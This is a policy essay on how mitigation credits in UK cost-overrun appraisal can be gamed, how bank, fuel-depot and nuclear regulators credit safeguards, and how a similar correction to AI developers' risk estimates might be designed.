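| Contributory factor | Share of uplift | Cautious score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate business case | 23% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Disputes and claims | 11% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Degree of innovation | 9% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Poor project intelligence | 6% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
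| Poor contractor capabilities | 5% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Share of uplift removed** | | 16.4% | 21.8% |
| **Remaining uplift** | | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| **Total cost** | | £142.6m | £139.9m |
| **Benefit-cost ratio** | | 1.47 | 1.50 |

Raising each score by 0.1 moves the hospital past the threshold. A reviewer would struggle to object to the increase, because the Treasury defines only the two ends of the scale.

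A team can gain more through its choice of project type. If it classed the hospital as a standard building, the uplift would start at 24 per cent and the ratio would be 1.69 without any mitigation. Reviewers would probably notice that, but the classification is more debatable when a building mixes standard and non-standard parts. HM Treasury tells appraisers to use their "best judgement" to split the cost between the two parts. Moving 10 per cent of the cost from non-standard to standard lowers the uplift by 2.7 percentage points, about as much as all five changes in the table combined.

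A team can also take full credit for mitigation it has only planned. If it later cancels a planned ground survey to save money, the uplift stays low unless someone goes back to check.

Averaging scores, as Edinburgh's managers did, also lets a team raise its score by splitting entries on the register. Suppose the team has removed a £1 million risk but done nothing about a £9 million one, so its average score is 0.5. If it splits the smaller risk into four entries of £250,000, the average rises to 0.8.

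Some teams replace the uplift with a quantified risk assessment (QRA), and there can be good reasons to do so. According to isurv's *Construction contingencies in infrastructure*, HS2 used an uplift for its second phase because the design was at an early stage, and gathered information about the route so that it could develop a QRA. But a team that wants a low figure can leave risks off the register or understate their probabilities. Our hospital would pass with any QRA allowance of £40 million or less, and a reviewer who thought this too low would have to work out which risks were missing.

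A team working backwards from the hospital's need to lose about 22 per cent of its uplift looks for scores that add up to 22. Teams can also work backwards openly, from a deadline. The National Audit Office described how the government announced in 2007 that police officers would have 10,000 mobile devices within 12 months, although introducing them effectively in a single force had taken about 30 months in earlier trials.

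HM Treasury has tried to make such thresholds matter less, and reported in its *Green Book Review 2025: One year on* that decisions no longer rest solely on single metrics such as benefit-cost ratios. That weakens one motive for gaming, but a fixed budget is also a threshold, as it was in Edinburgh.

### Motives in transport

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI drew on 13 interviews for their 2004 guidance. Several interviewees said that local transport authorities "play the game" by keeping budgets low and emphasising benefits. One planner described how hard it is to tell councillors the real cost: "You know that the budget is too low".

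The authorities had good reason to underestimate costs. Central government generally paid for major schemes, including any overruns, and authorities competed with each other for the money. The government had not cancelled any major scheme for going over budget once its business case had passed. An authority that submitted a realistic estimate for a tramway risked losing to a rival that submitted a low one, so even planners who disliked underestimating felt pressure to do it.

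But most interviewees blamed routine more than intent to cheat. One project manager first called the behaviour intentional, then corrected himself and said people just knew they were competing and nobody had paid much attention to costs.

This evidence is anecdotal. Six of the 13 interviewees worked for the Department for Transport, and only one, the director of Nottingham's tram project, was listed as running a local scheme. The interviews also took place before the department introduced its own uplifts. They show why a team might inflate its mitigation scores, but not that any team did.

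In a 2013 report, the National Audit Office described over-optimism as "unconscious or deliberate" and noted that half of its recent reports on major projects had raised problems with estimates. It relied on case studies and did not try to measure how much of the optimism was deliberate. Some of the errors involved neither overconfidence nor gaming. For example, an arithmetical mistake led one department to predict that a housing scheme would create about 140,000 homes, when the correct figure from its model was about 108,000.

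The Behavioural Insights Team's *An Exploration of Potential Behavioural Biases in Project Delivery* (2017) examined the Department for Transport's major projects. Researchers interviewed 13 people, reviewed documents from seven projects and sat in on six meetings. They concentrated on planning and schedules and left out optimism bias in costs, because the department already had a process for managing it, so the study does not settle whether the reductions are gamed.

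Even there, the records were too incomplete for the researchers to measure delays. Of the six projects with reporting data, none had all the milestone dates they wanted, and one had no dates. They also found that planners received little feedback on the accuracy of their estimates, so overconfident planners had few chances to learn.

### Hospitals and flood defences

Hospital planners in Scotland have used a scoring template that limits their discretion. In the version that NHS Ayrshire and Arran completed for a proposed treatment centre, the weight of each factor was fixed, and the team could only select a category for each one. The form had a space to explain each choice. The selections reduced the project's optimism-bias uplift from an upper bound of 22 per cent to 9.28 per cent.

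That reduction removed about 58 per cent of the uplift. The Treasury's imaginary hospital lost 24 per cent of its uplift, and Edinburgh's tramway lost 45 per cent at first and eventually all of it. Three cases, one of them invented, cannot show what is typical. More figures appear in project documents, such as the appendices on optimism-bias factors in the *HS2 Cost and Risk Model Report*, but nobody seems to have collected them.

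Auditors have examined hospital costs but have not tested the scores behind them. The National Audit Office's *Update on the New Hospital Programme* (2026) reported that costs could be about 50 per cent higher than the 2023 estimates for the 35 schemes it could compare. The Department of Health and Social Care attributed about half of the increase to inflation, because it now plans to build the hospitals later. The rest came from new analysis of building costs, including environmental and safety requirements, and from changes in the size of schemes. The auditors did not assess individual schemes in detail, so their findings neither support nor rule out gaming.

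Defra, the environment department, adapted the Treasury's method for flood defences in its interim guidance, *Revisions to Economic Appraisal Procedures* (2003). The starting uplift was 60 per cent for an early strategy and 30 per cent for a scheme with a detailed design. It applied to operating and maintenance costs as well as construction. Defra based the lower figure on its own accounts, which suggested that optimism bias roughly halved between the two stages.

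Appraisers could reduce a factor's share of the uplift if they had taken "demonstrable action" against the risk, or had other evidence that the risk was less relevant to their scheme. In Defra's example, environmental impact accounts for 13 per cent of the uplift on a strategy, and halving that share lowers the uplift from 60 to 56 per cent. Unlike the Treasury, Defra also told appraisers to increase a factor's share if their project was riskier than average, perhaps because the design was innovative.

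Defra did not allow reductions for causes labelled "other", which made up 11 per cent of the total, so the minimum uplift was 6.6 per cent for strategies and 3.3 per cent for detailed schemes. The Environment Agency could instead use the 95 per cent confidence level from a full Monte Carlo analysis. That standard is demanding, but it still depends on which risks the analysts include. There appears to be no published audit of how flood authorities used these rules.

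### Who checks the scores?

The Treasury wants someone independent to verify mitigation before a team reduces its uplift, but it does not specify who should choose or pay that person. Under NHS England's *Capital investment and property business case approval guidance* (2023), business cases at or above set financial limits need approval from NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care. Below those limits, an NHS trust's board can approve its own business cases, including one for a new building it wants.

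Outside approval does not ensure that anyone has verified the mitigation scores. An official can read the scores and approve a business case without asking to see the ground survey or the contractor's record.

In 2004, Flyvbjerg found that transport consultants helped local authorities write their plans, appraised major projects for them, and audited appraisals for the Department for Transport. A consultancy typically followed a project through all its main stages, so it had an interest in seeing the project approved. The consultants replied that they used the same approach whoever was paying, and that their reputation was their main asset. One project manager doubted that reputation was decisive and thought many consultants had an incentive to keep borderline projects going.

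Partnerships UK, which the government set up to support partnerships with private companies, had a different incentive. Its fee for advising on a project often depended on whether the project met its budget. Paying verifiers partly by results would give them a reason to challenge generous scores, although they might have to wait years for the money.

Senior officials do challenge projects. The Behavioural Insights Team watched board members question assumptions at two project governance meetings, and interviewees valued the questions they got from the department's investment committee. Junior staff had less access to outside views. This doesn't show how often anyone independent compares mitigation scores with the evidence, and there seems to be no public record of it.

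### Signs that would reveal gaming

Gaming and overconfidence should leave different patterns in the data. Overconfident teams will underestimate their uplifts whether or not their projects need a low uplift to be approved, while teams that game the scores have most reason to do so when an honest score would lead to rejection.

One sign of gaming would be a cluster of projects just above a threshold. If the threshold is a ratio of 1.5, honest appraisals with ratios close to 1.5 should fall above and below it in roughly equal numbers. Of 40 projects with ratios between 1.45 and 1.55, about 20 should pass. By chance alone, 30 or more would pass in only about one in 900 such samples.

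A cluster can have innocent causes, because a team whose project narrowly fails may redesign it to cost less or never submit it. An auditor would therefore need earlier drafts. If the ratio improved because the team dropped a car park, the basic estimate should have changed. If only the mitigation scores changed, and nobody had done a new survey or signed a new contract, the auditor would have good reason to suspect gaming.

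If the reductions bore no relation to outturns, the scores would be worthless, but the cause could be overconfidence rather than gaming. A sharper test would compare projects that received the same reduction but differed in how much they needed it. Suppose two groups of hospitals cut their uplifts from 51 to 39 per cent. One group would have passed appraisal anyway, and the other passed only because of the reduction. If the first group overran by 40 per cent on average and the second by 55 per cent, the need to pass probably influenced the scores. The auditor would still have to check that the second group's projects were not harder to build.

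Defra's two-way rule would allow a simpler check. Its 60 per cent starting figure was meant to be an average, so unless practice has improved since Defra set it, increases and reductions should roughly cancel out across many schemes. If nearly every authority claimed a reduction, some of those claims would have to be wrong.

### Would teams still reduce risks without the credit?

If reductions ended, sponsors could no longer game them, but they could also have less incentive to prevent overruns. A sponsor who does not pay for overruns would have little reason to spend money on mitigation that only made the project look more expensive.

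With reductions, though, that sponsor gets the lower uplift whether or not the mitigation works. Making sponsors pay part of any overrun would reward results instead. If the measures in the Treasury's hospital example do save £12.34 million, a sponsor liable for 25 per cent of overruns would save about £3.1 million by spending £890,000, even with no reduction in the uplift. Flyvbjerg recommended that the department look into sharing costs this way. Local authorities had recently begun to contribute up to 25 per cent of the cost of new light rail schemes. His interviewees were reluctant to extend the idea to all projects and to overruns, partly because local authorities had limited revenue.

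Large uplifts can cause a different problem if project managers can spend the extra money. Flyvbjerg warned that available budgets "often tend to get used". A manager with £151 million for a £100 million hospital has less reason to resist expensive changes than one with £120 million. Managers also know more about their costs than the department does, so officials may be unable to tell necessary spending from waste. These are reasons to control access to the money rather than lower the forecast.

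### Comparing the remedies

Holding contingency centrally separates the forecast from the budget. In 2003, Defra used the full uplift to judge whether a flood scheme was worthwhile but left it out of the sum it approved. The approved sum had its own contingency, generally no more than 20 per cent. Keeping the uplift out of the budget reduces the temptation to spend it, but a team that needs a better benefit-cost ratio still has a reason to inflate its scores.

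A shared reserve also lets one project use up money that others may need. The £60 billion estimate for the New Hospital Programme includes about £12.4 billion for unanticipated cost increases, which the health department expects to need. The National Audit Office found little contingency for the years up to 2029–30 and warned that overspending on early hospitals could reduce the reserve and delay later ones.

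Fixed uplifts for each stage remove the mitigation factors that teams could argue about. However, they treat careful and careless teams alike, and may encourage teams to rush to the next stage to get a lower uplift. The government's *Review of implications for the civil service and wider public sector* lists awarding the main construction contracts before the design was mature enough among HS2's failings. A fixed schedule would still have given HS2 the lower uplift for that stage.

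As a compromise while reductions continue, Moran and Shreedhar propose raising the lower bounds so that each project type has a range of only 10 percentage points. The hospital's uplift could then fall only to 41 per cent, giving a ratio of 1.49, so no set of scores could bring the ratio to 1.5. An exceptionally well-prepared hospital would also fail, so the narrower range makes sense only if documented mitigation rarely prevents more than a small part of the usual overrun.

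If outsiders do the scoring, teams that deserve a larger reduction can still get one. The Behavioural Insights Team recommended "red teams", which challenge a project's assumptions and can produce an estimate without relying on the project team's figures. Highways England was already using them for costs. Flyvbjerg suggested a permanent appraisal unit for larger local schemes, with senior officials willing to back it when it refused to endorse a project. Outside scorers should help with honest overconfidence, since people judge others' plans more realistically than their own. They offer less protection against gaming if the project team chooses them, pays them and controls what they see.

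## How do other regulators give credit for safeguards?

Banks, fuel depots and nuclear plants also calculate their own risks for a regulator, and they benefit when the estimate is low. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. A depot whose safeguards appear reliable can avoid buying more. Their regulators have tried several ways to limit how much a firm can gain from its own figures, with mixed results.

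### Counting a bank's bad days

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for national bank supervisors. It lets banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need for market risk, the risk that prices move against them. Supervisors then multiply the modelled figure by a number that depends on how accurate the model's recent forecasts were.

The test uses value at risk, which is the model's estimate of the loss that the bank will not exceed on 99 days out of 100. Over 250 trading days, about a year, losses should exceed an accurate model's estimate on two or three days, which the Committee calls exceptions. The table compares the multipliers in the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, which describes the earlier rule, with those in its *Internal models approach*, in effect since January 2023.

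| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Earlier multiplier | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current multipliers are half as large because they apply to a different measure of potential loss. The penalty is proportionally about the same, and ten exceptions raise the multiplier by a third under either rule.

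The Committee based the penalty on the size of the error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98 per cent of days. If daily results follow a bell curve, multiplying the forecast by about 1.14 restores 99 per cent coverage, which raises the multiplier from 3 to roughly 3.4.

A year of results cannot reliably separate good models from bad ones. An accurate model has an 11 per cent chance of five or more exceptions, while a model that covers only 98 per cent of days has a 44 per cent chance of staying in the green zone. The Basel Committee therefore expected supervisors to raise the multiplier in the amber zone unless the bank could show that its model was sound. In the red zone the increase is almost automatic, because an accurate model would produce ten exceptions in only about three years out of 10,000. The Committee allowed for market upheavals that cause many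 exceptions at once, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

Banks have few ways to lower their count of exceptions. If a bank cannot produce a day's forecast or result, that day counts as an exception. The bank must also run the test twice, once on its actual results and once on the results it would have had without trading that day, and use the higher count. This prevents fees or lucky trades from hiding a bad forecast.

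A bank can lose the credit altogether. The supervisor may ban a seriously flawed model, and a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to use a standard formula instead. A desk must also use the formula if it clearly fails a separate test of whether its model leaves out important risks. It can return to its own model only after passing that test and meeting the limit on exceptions over the previous 12 months. A bank with no exceptions in a year gets no extra credit, because the multiplier never falls below 1.5.

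### Why banks lost credit for their controls

Operational risk covers losses from events such as fraud, computer failures and legal penalties. The Basel II accord of 2004 let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they had to hold against these losses, under an option called the Advanced Measurement Approach. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could adjust the result for the quality of its internal controls. It could also reduce the total by up to 20 per cent to reflect its insurance.

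These models had to estimate a loss that the bank would exceed in only one year out of a thousand, so supervisors could not check them by counting exceptions. If losses in fact exceeded a model's figure in one year out of a hundred, ten times as often as they should, the model would still have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without an exception. A regulator of AI developers would have the same trouble checking estimates of rare disasters.

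In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the approach. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cited the complexity of the models and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' capital figures hard to compare and eroded confidence in them. *The Basel Committee's New Approach to Operational Risk Capital in Banks* (2016), a note by the insurance broker Marsh, quotes another reason, "insufficient capital levels for some banks". The Committee objected that supervisors could not rely on each bank's model to measure the effect of internal controls, but it did not argue that the controls themselves were useless.

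The final replacement, adopted in December 2017, has one formula for all banks. It starts with a charge based on the size of the bank's business. For all but the smallest banks, it multiplies this by a figure that depends on past losses:

multiplier = ln(1.718 + (L ÷ B)^0.8)

Here B is the starting charge, L is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years, and ln is the natural logarithm. If B is £1 billion and losses average £67 million a year, L is also about £1 billion and the multiplier is 1. Halving the losses lowers it to 0.83. A bank with no losses would still have a multiplier of 0.54.

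A bank with good controls can therefore still get a reduction, but only after those controls have kept losses low for years, and the reduction is limited. Insurance helps only when the insurer has paid a claim. National authorities can set the multiplier at 1 for every bank, which removes the credit.

Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) criticised the change in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*. They found the proposed formula unstable and insensitive to risk, and preferred to standardise the banks' own models. Past losses are also slow to reflect improvements, since a bank that fixes a serious weakness today may carry the old losses in its average for a decade.

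### Multiplying safeguards at fuel depots

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, and the vapour exploded. A diagram by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows how both safeguards failed. The tank's gauge stuck, which disabled the alarms that relied on it, and a separate high-level switch had been left in the wrong position.

Regulators and the fuel industry then recommended layer of protection analysis, a method for deciding whether a site has enough safeguards. An analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, then multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose a tank's gauge fails once in 10 years. An alarm should alert an operator to stop the flow, but the alarm or the operator fails one time in 10. An automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The tank would then overflow 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times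 a year on average, or once in 10,000 years.

The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. The table shows what happens to the same tank if its safeguards share a part.

| Shared part | Expected time between overflows |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 years |
| The alarm and shut-off close the same valve, which sticks one time in 200 | About 1,800 years |
| The alarm takes its reading from the failed gauge | 1,000 years |
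| The alarm and shut-off both take their readings from the failed gauge | 10 years |

The valve rarely fails, but when it does, both safeguards fail. This happens 0.5 per cent of the time, five times the 0.1 per cent you get by multiplying the two safeguards' failure rates.

The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance by a joint group of regulators and industry, gives credit to a safeguard only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective safeguard has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, so an alarm gets no credit unless someone can respond to it and stop the flow. A safeguard is auditable if the site can keep testing it and recording the results, which is necessary because equipment wears out and people forget their training.

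The guidance also applies limits from IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. A safeguard that works through a site's ordinary control system, or any automatic protection that does not meet the standard, can reduce the estimated risk by a factor of 10 at most. A firm also cannot assume that its ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in 11 years, even if its own records show a lower rate. A firm that wants more credit has to design, test and manage the system to the standard.

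Firms at 50 British sites had to submit their analyses to the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes what the authority's reviewers found. At one site, an operator read the tank's gauge and a colleague checked the level by hand. The firm gave each a one in 1,000 chance of error and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But colleagues tend to trust each other. If the second operator missed half of the first one's mistakes, the real figure would be one in 2,000, 500 times higher.

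The starting figure of one in 1,000 was doubtful too, since the firm had taken it from a generic table of unknown origin. An engineer at another firm could justify his company's error rates only by saying that it had always used them. Some firms used data on blowouts at offshore platforms to estimate the chance of a vapour cloud igniting. Others claimed credit twice for having few staff on site, once because people were unlikely to be near the explosion and again because they were unlikely to die in it. Chambers and Pearson thought the supporting evidence had improved since 2006, but it still varied widely.

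To prevent tank overflows, the COMAH Competent Authority (2025) expects relevant fuel sites to have an automatic shut-off that is physically and electrically separate from the tank's gauge. It does not rely on firms' calculations to establish that the two are independent.

### Portable equipment at nuclear plants

After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling. The plants bought portable generators, pumps and compressors, which they call FLEX equipment. This equipment could also help in more ordinary emergencies, so plants wanted to include it in their probabilistic risk assessments, which are models that estimate how often combinations of failures would lead to a serious accident. *Maximizing the Benefit of Portable Equipment*, a bulletin from the trade association NEI, promoted doing so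 as a way to increase safety and cut operating costs.

Nobody had good figures for how often the portable equipment failed. The industry's research institute, EPRI (2017), called the data "extremely limited" and doubted whether the usual methods for estimating human error would suit all the tasks involved in using it. NRC staff told the industry that qualitative arguments could not replace numbers in these models.

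*NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis* (Montecalvo, 2020) reports that the NRC nevertheless allowed some credit before it had industry-wide data. Each plant estimated failure rates from its own short record, so the estimates were very uncertain. To improve them, an association of plant owners collected test and maintenance records for 589 pieces of equipment across the country.

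NRC staff and outside statisticians audited the draft results in spring 2020. The NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) found that the owners had not defined what counted as a failure. Some generator tests counted as successes because staff had used battery charging cables, although it was unclear whether the cables would be available in an emergency. Some machines had probably run without a full load, which can hide faults. A single test might also have counted twice if it met both a monthly and an annual requirement.

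For 11 of the 32 failure rates, data were so sparse that the owners had used data from permanently installed equipment and adjusted them by judgement. They had not yet analysed common causes of failure, which matter if a plant relies on a spare. Two generators that each fail 3 per cent of the time would both fail only 0.09 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, but a batch of bad fuel could stop both.

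These flaws mostly made the equipment look more reliable than it was, but the draft still showed that portable machines were usually less reliable than installed ones. Montecalvo reported that portable diesel generators were three times as likely to fail to start and failed five times as often while running. One type of pump failed 80 times as often while running. Assuming that a portable generator would start as reliably as an installed one would have given a plant too much credit.

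The owners' revised work, *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022), merged the equipment into five broader groups and added written definitions of failure. The better data gave plants and inspectors a common set of failure rates about ten years after the order to buy the equipment. The NRC does not appear to have set a numerical cap or withdrawn credit from plants that had claimed it earlier.

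### Does an optimism-bias uplift meet the same conditions?

These regulators came to want evidence of how a safeguard performs, and someone outside the firm who could reject it. Where firms multiply the effects of several safeguards, the safeguards must fail independently of each other. Bank and process-safety rules also limit the credit, and firms can lose it. The Treasury's uplift only partly meets these conditions.

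Performance is hard to show for a single project. A bank produces 250 results a year, while a hospital building project produces one outturn, often years after the team claimed a lower uplift. A department could pool its projects, though. If it set its reduced uplifts at P80, about 10 out of 50 completed projects should exceed their adjusted estimates. By the Basel Committee's method, the amber zone would begin at 15 projects. If the uplifts were accurate, 15 or more would exceed their estimates only about 6 per cent of the time. The Treasury does not require departments to keep such a count. It asks for evidence that a team has taken a precaution, but not that the precaution has reduced overruns before.

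Shared causes distort an uplift less than they distort a fuel depot's calculation, because the Treasury adds reductions together instead of multiplying them. But a project can get credit for the same ground survey under both "site characteristics" and "project intelligence". Precautions can also share a weakness. In Edinburgh, the finished design and the relocated pipes were supposed to remove separate risks, but both depended on TIE completing its preparatory work on time.

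Outside checking is also weaker under the Treasury's rule. The bank supervisor, the COMAH authority and the NRC can all reject a firm's figures, whereas the Treasury does not specify who should verify a team's mitigation. The Treasury sets no minimum uplift either, although Defra set one for flood schemes.

The largest gap is that the Treasury's procedure has no step that automatically restores an uplift when planned mitigation fails. Under a rule like the one for trading desks, TIE would have had to return to the full uplift once it was clear that the builders had not accepted the design risk, and keep it until the risk had gone.

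## What would the same rule look like for AI developers?

An AI regulator that copied the Treasury's rule would multiply a developer's estimate of the risk of serious harm by a standard factor, then lower that factor as the developer produced evidence. Such a scheme is hypothetical. The main European and American rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) require developers to assess or disclose their risks, but they don't include a standard factor for raising a developer's estimate or a way for developers to earn a lower factor.

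### The nearest existing rules

The closest equivalent to an optimism-bias uplift is a safety margin in the European Union's code of practice, which describes one way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign the code must set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to apply these criteria with a margin that allows for flaws in the risk assessment, later improvements in the model, and people getting around its safeguards. One consideration it lists is how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, an outside view like the one transport planners use.

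However, the developer chooses the size of the margin. If it estimates a risk at 1 in 100,000 a year and accepts anything below 1 in 10,000, it has a tenfold margin, and the code contains no figure to compare that with. Signing the code is also voluntary, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to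 require such audits.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could therefore sincerely underestimate its risk and still comply. The law's effect will depend largely on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

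Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants legislation to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in more detail. Companies would assess the risk whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The other two principles would limit the use of new models to build their successors and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

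The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. That power would let officials reject a developer's conclusion, but none of the five principles includes a standard correction to the developer's figures.

### The estimate and the correction

Regulators can only adjust a risk estimate for optimism if it is a number, and AI developers rarely give one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. A regulator can't apply a multiplier such as 100 to "low", so it would have to ask for the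 probability of a defined harm over a defined period, such as the chance that a model helps someone kill more than 50 people within a year.

A developer that expected the regulator to multiply its risk estimate by 100 could also divide its honest figure by 100 before submitting it. Reviewers can check a cost estimate by pricing the steel and labour, but they have no comparable way to check a risk estimate. The regulator would therefore need to prescribe a method of estimation, have outsiders repeat the calculation, and perhaps set a minimum estimate for each class of model.

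A regulator would also struggle to set the size of the correction, because it would have few or no AI catastrophes to compare with developers' forecasts. It could use more frequent events instead. If developers predicted that one dangerous request in 10,000 would get past their filters, and outside testers typically got one in 100 through, the predictions would have been too low by a factor of 100. That record would justify a correction for overrated filters, but it would be much weaker evidence about harms that nobody has seen yet.

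Suppose the regulator nevertheless settles on 100. Following the Treasury, it then divides the correction among the reasons why estimates may be too low, and scores the developer's evidence on each one. Unlike the Treasury, it would do well to define the points between 0 and 1:

- 0 for an unsupported assertion
- 0.25 for the developer's own documented tests
- 0.5 for tests that an outsider has repeated
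- 1 for a prediction that an outsider has checked against results in real use

The table applies this scale to an imaginary developer. The shares are invented too.

| Why the estimate may be too low | Share of correction | Developer's evidence | Score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests missed a dangerous ability | 30% | An outsider repeated the tests | 0.5 | 15% |
| Safeguards work less often than claimed | 20% | Failures in real use matched the prediction | 1 | 20% |
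| Safeguards fail together | 20% | The developer ran its own tests | 0.25 | 5% |
| Harm comes about in a way nobody foresaw | 30% | None | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 40% |

### Two ways to take off 40 per cent

The developer has earned back 40 per cent of a correction of 100. The most direct way to apply this is to reduce the excess. A correction of 1 would leave the estimate unchanged, so the excess is 99:

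remaining correction = 1 + (full correction − 1) × (1 − credit)

This gives 1 + 99 × 0.6, or about 60. The regulator could instead reduce the correction on a logarithmic scale, which counts in powers of ten:

remaining correction = (full correction)^(1 − credit)

A correction of 100 is two powers of ten. Removing 40 per cent leaves 1.2 powers, and 10^1.2 is about 16.

Suppose the developer estimates its risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the regulator's limit is 1 in 5,000. The full correction raises the estimate to 1 in 1,000. Given the same evidence and scores, the linear reduction produces a corrected risk of about 1 in 1,700, so the model fails, while the logarithmic reduction produces about 1 in 6,300, so it passes.

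| Credit earned | Remaining correction, linear | Remaining correction, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 40 |
| 40% | 60 | 16 |
| 60% | 41 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 21 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 11 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The choice between the linear and logarithmic methods matters little for the Treasury. In its hospital example, mitigation removed 24.2 per cent of a 51 per cent uplift, which leaves 39 per cent by the linear method and 37 per cent by the logarithmic one, a difference of £2 million on a £100 million building. The methods diverge as the correction grows, and small probabilities may need very large corrections. Hospitals rarely cost three times their estimate, but a developer could easily underestimate a risk by a factor of 100, putting it at 1 in 100,000 when it is 1 in 1,000.

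The right method depends on what the credit means. If 40 per cent credit means a 40 per cent chance that the developer's estimate is right and a 60 per cent chance that it is 100 times too low, the expected risk is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 100 = 60.4 times the estimate, which matches the linear result. The logarithmic result of 16 would be far too low, because most of the expected risk comes from the case where the estimate is 100 times too low. Evidence that leaves a 60 per cent chance of a hundredfold error can't reduce the expected risk by much more than 40 per cent.

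The logarithmic method fits cases where errors multiply. Suppose a developer has underestimated both the number of dangerous requests and the proportion that get past its filter, each by a factor of ten. Together these errors make the estimate 100 times too low. If the developer corrects the first error, the estimate is still ten times too low. With 50 per cent credit, the logarithmic method gives the required correction factor of ten, while the linear method gives about 50.

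But errors can also add up. If a developer overlooks two separate routes to harm, each adding about 50 times the stated risk, closing one leaves the other open, so the correction should still be about 50.

A cautious regulator would probably use the linear method unless the developer could show that its errors multiply. Developers would prefer the logarithmic method because it is more generous at every level of credit between zero and 100 per cent. But under the linear method, raising the credit from 90 to 100 per cent cuts the corrected risk to about an eleventh of its previous value, so a slightly generous score near the top of the scale could greatly reduce the corrected risk. This is one reason to stop developers from earning full credit.

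### Counting a safeguard twice

A developer's risk estimate usually assumes that its safeguards work. Suppose a model without a filter would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling serious harm in a year. The developer adds a filter it believes stops 99 out of 100 attempts, and reports a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the regulator then lowers the correction for optimism bias because the developer has a filter, the filter counts twice, first in the estimate and then in the correction.

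A developer should earn credit for evidence that its estimate is accurate. If the filter actually stops only 90 out of 100 attempts, the true risk is 1 in 10,000, ten times the reported figure. Outside tests that confirm the 99 per cent rate remove this reason for doubt, so the developer earns credit for them. A developer that installs a second filter should lower its estimate, but ask for a smaller correction only when it has evidence that the second filter performs as claimed.

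Under the Treasury's method, the hospital's basic estimate left out much of the cost of things going wrong, so preventing a problem brought the likely final cost closer to that estimate. An AI developer's figure, by contrast, normally already includes the benefit of prevention when the regulator sees it.

Developers who rely more on a safeguard need a larger correction for it. If a developer claims that a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and it turns out to be useless, the risk is 100 times the estimate. If the developer had claimed 90 per cent, the risk would be ten times the estimate. The Treasury can publish one set of shares for all non-standard buildings, but an AI regulator would have to recalculate them for each estimate. To do that, it would also need developers to report their estimates both with and without safeguards.

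If a developer leaves a backup safeguard out of its estimate to be cautious, it could reasonably ask for some credit, as long as it doesn't keep that credit after adding the backup to the estimate.

### A floor, an expiry date and lost credit

In the example, 30 per cent of the correction covers harms that nobody has foreseen, and no evidence can reduce that part. A developer with full marks for everything else would still face a correction factor of about 31 by the linear method, or 4 by the logarithmic one. Defra's flood guidance also set a minimum correction that evidence could not reduce.

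A floor on the correction does not stop a developer from submitting a tiny estimate. If a developer reported a risk of 1 in 10 million, even multiplying that by 31 would raise it to only about 1 in 320,000. So the rule also needs the minimum starting estimate.

Credit should also expire, because AI models change much faster than buildings. If it lasted six months, verification could use up much of that time. METR published its review of the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later, so six months of credit starting in mid-July would have had only about ten weeks left.

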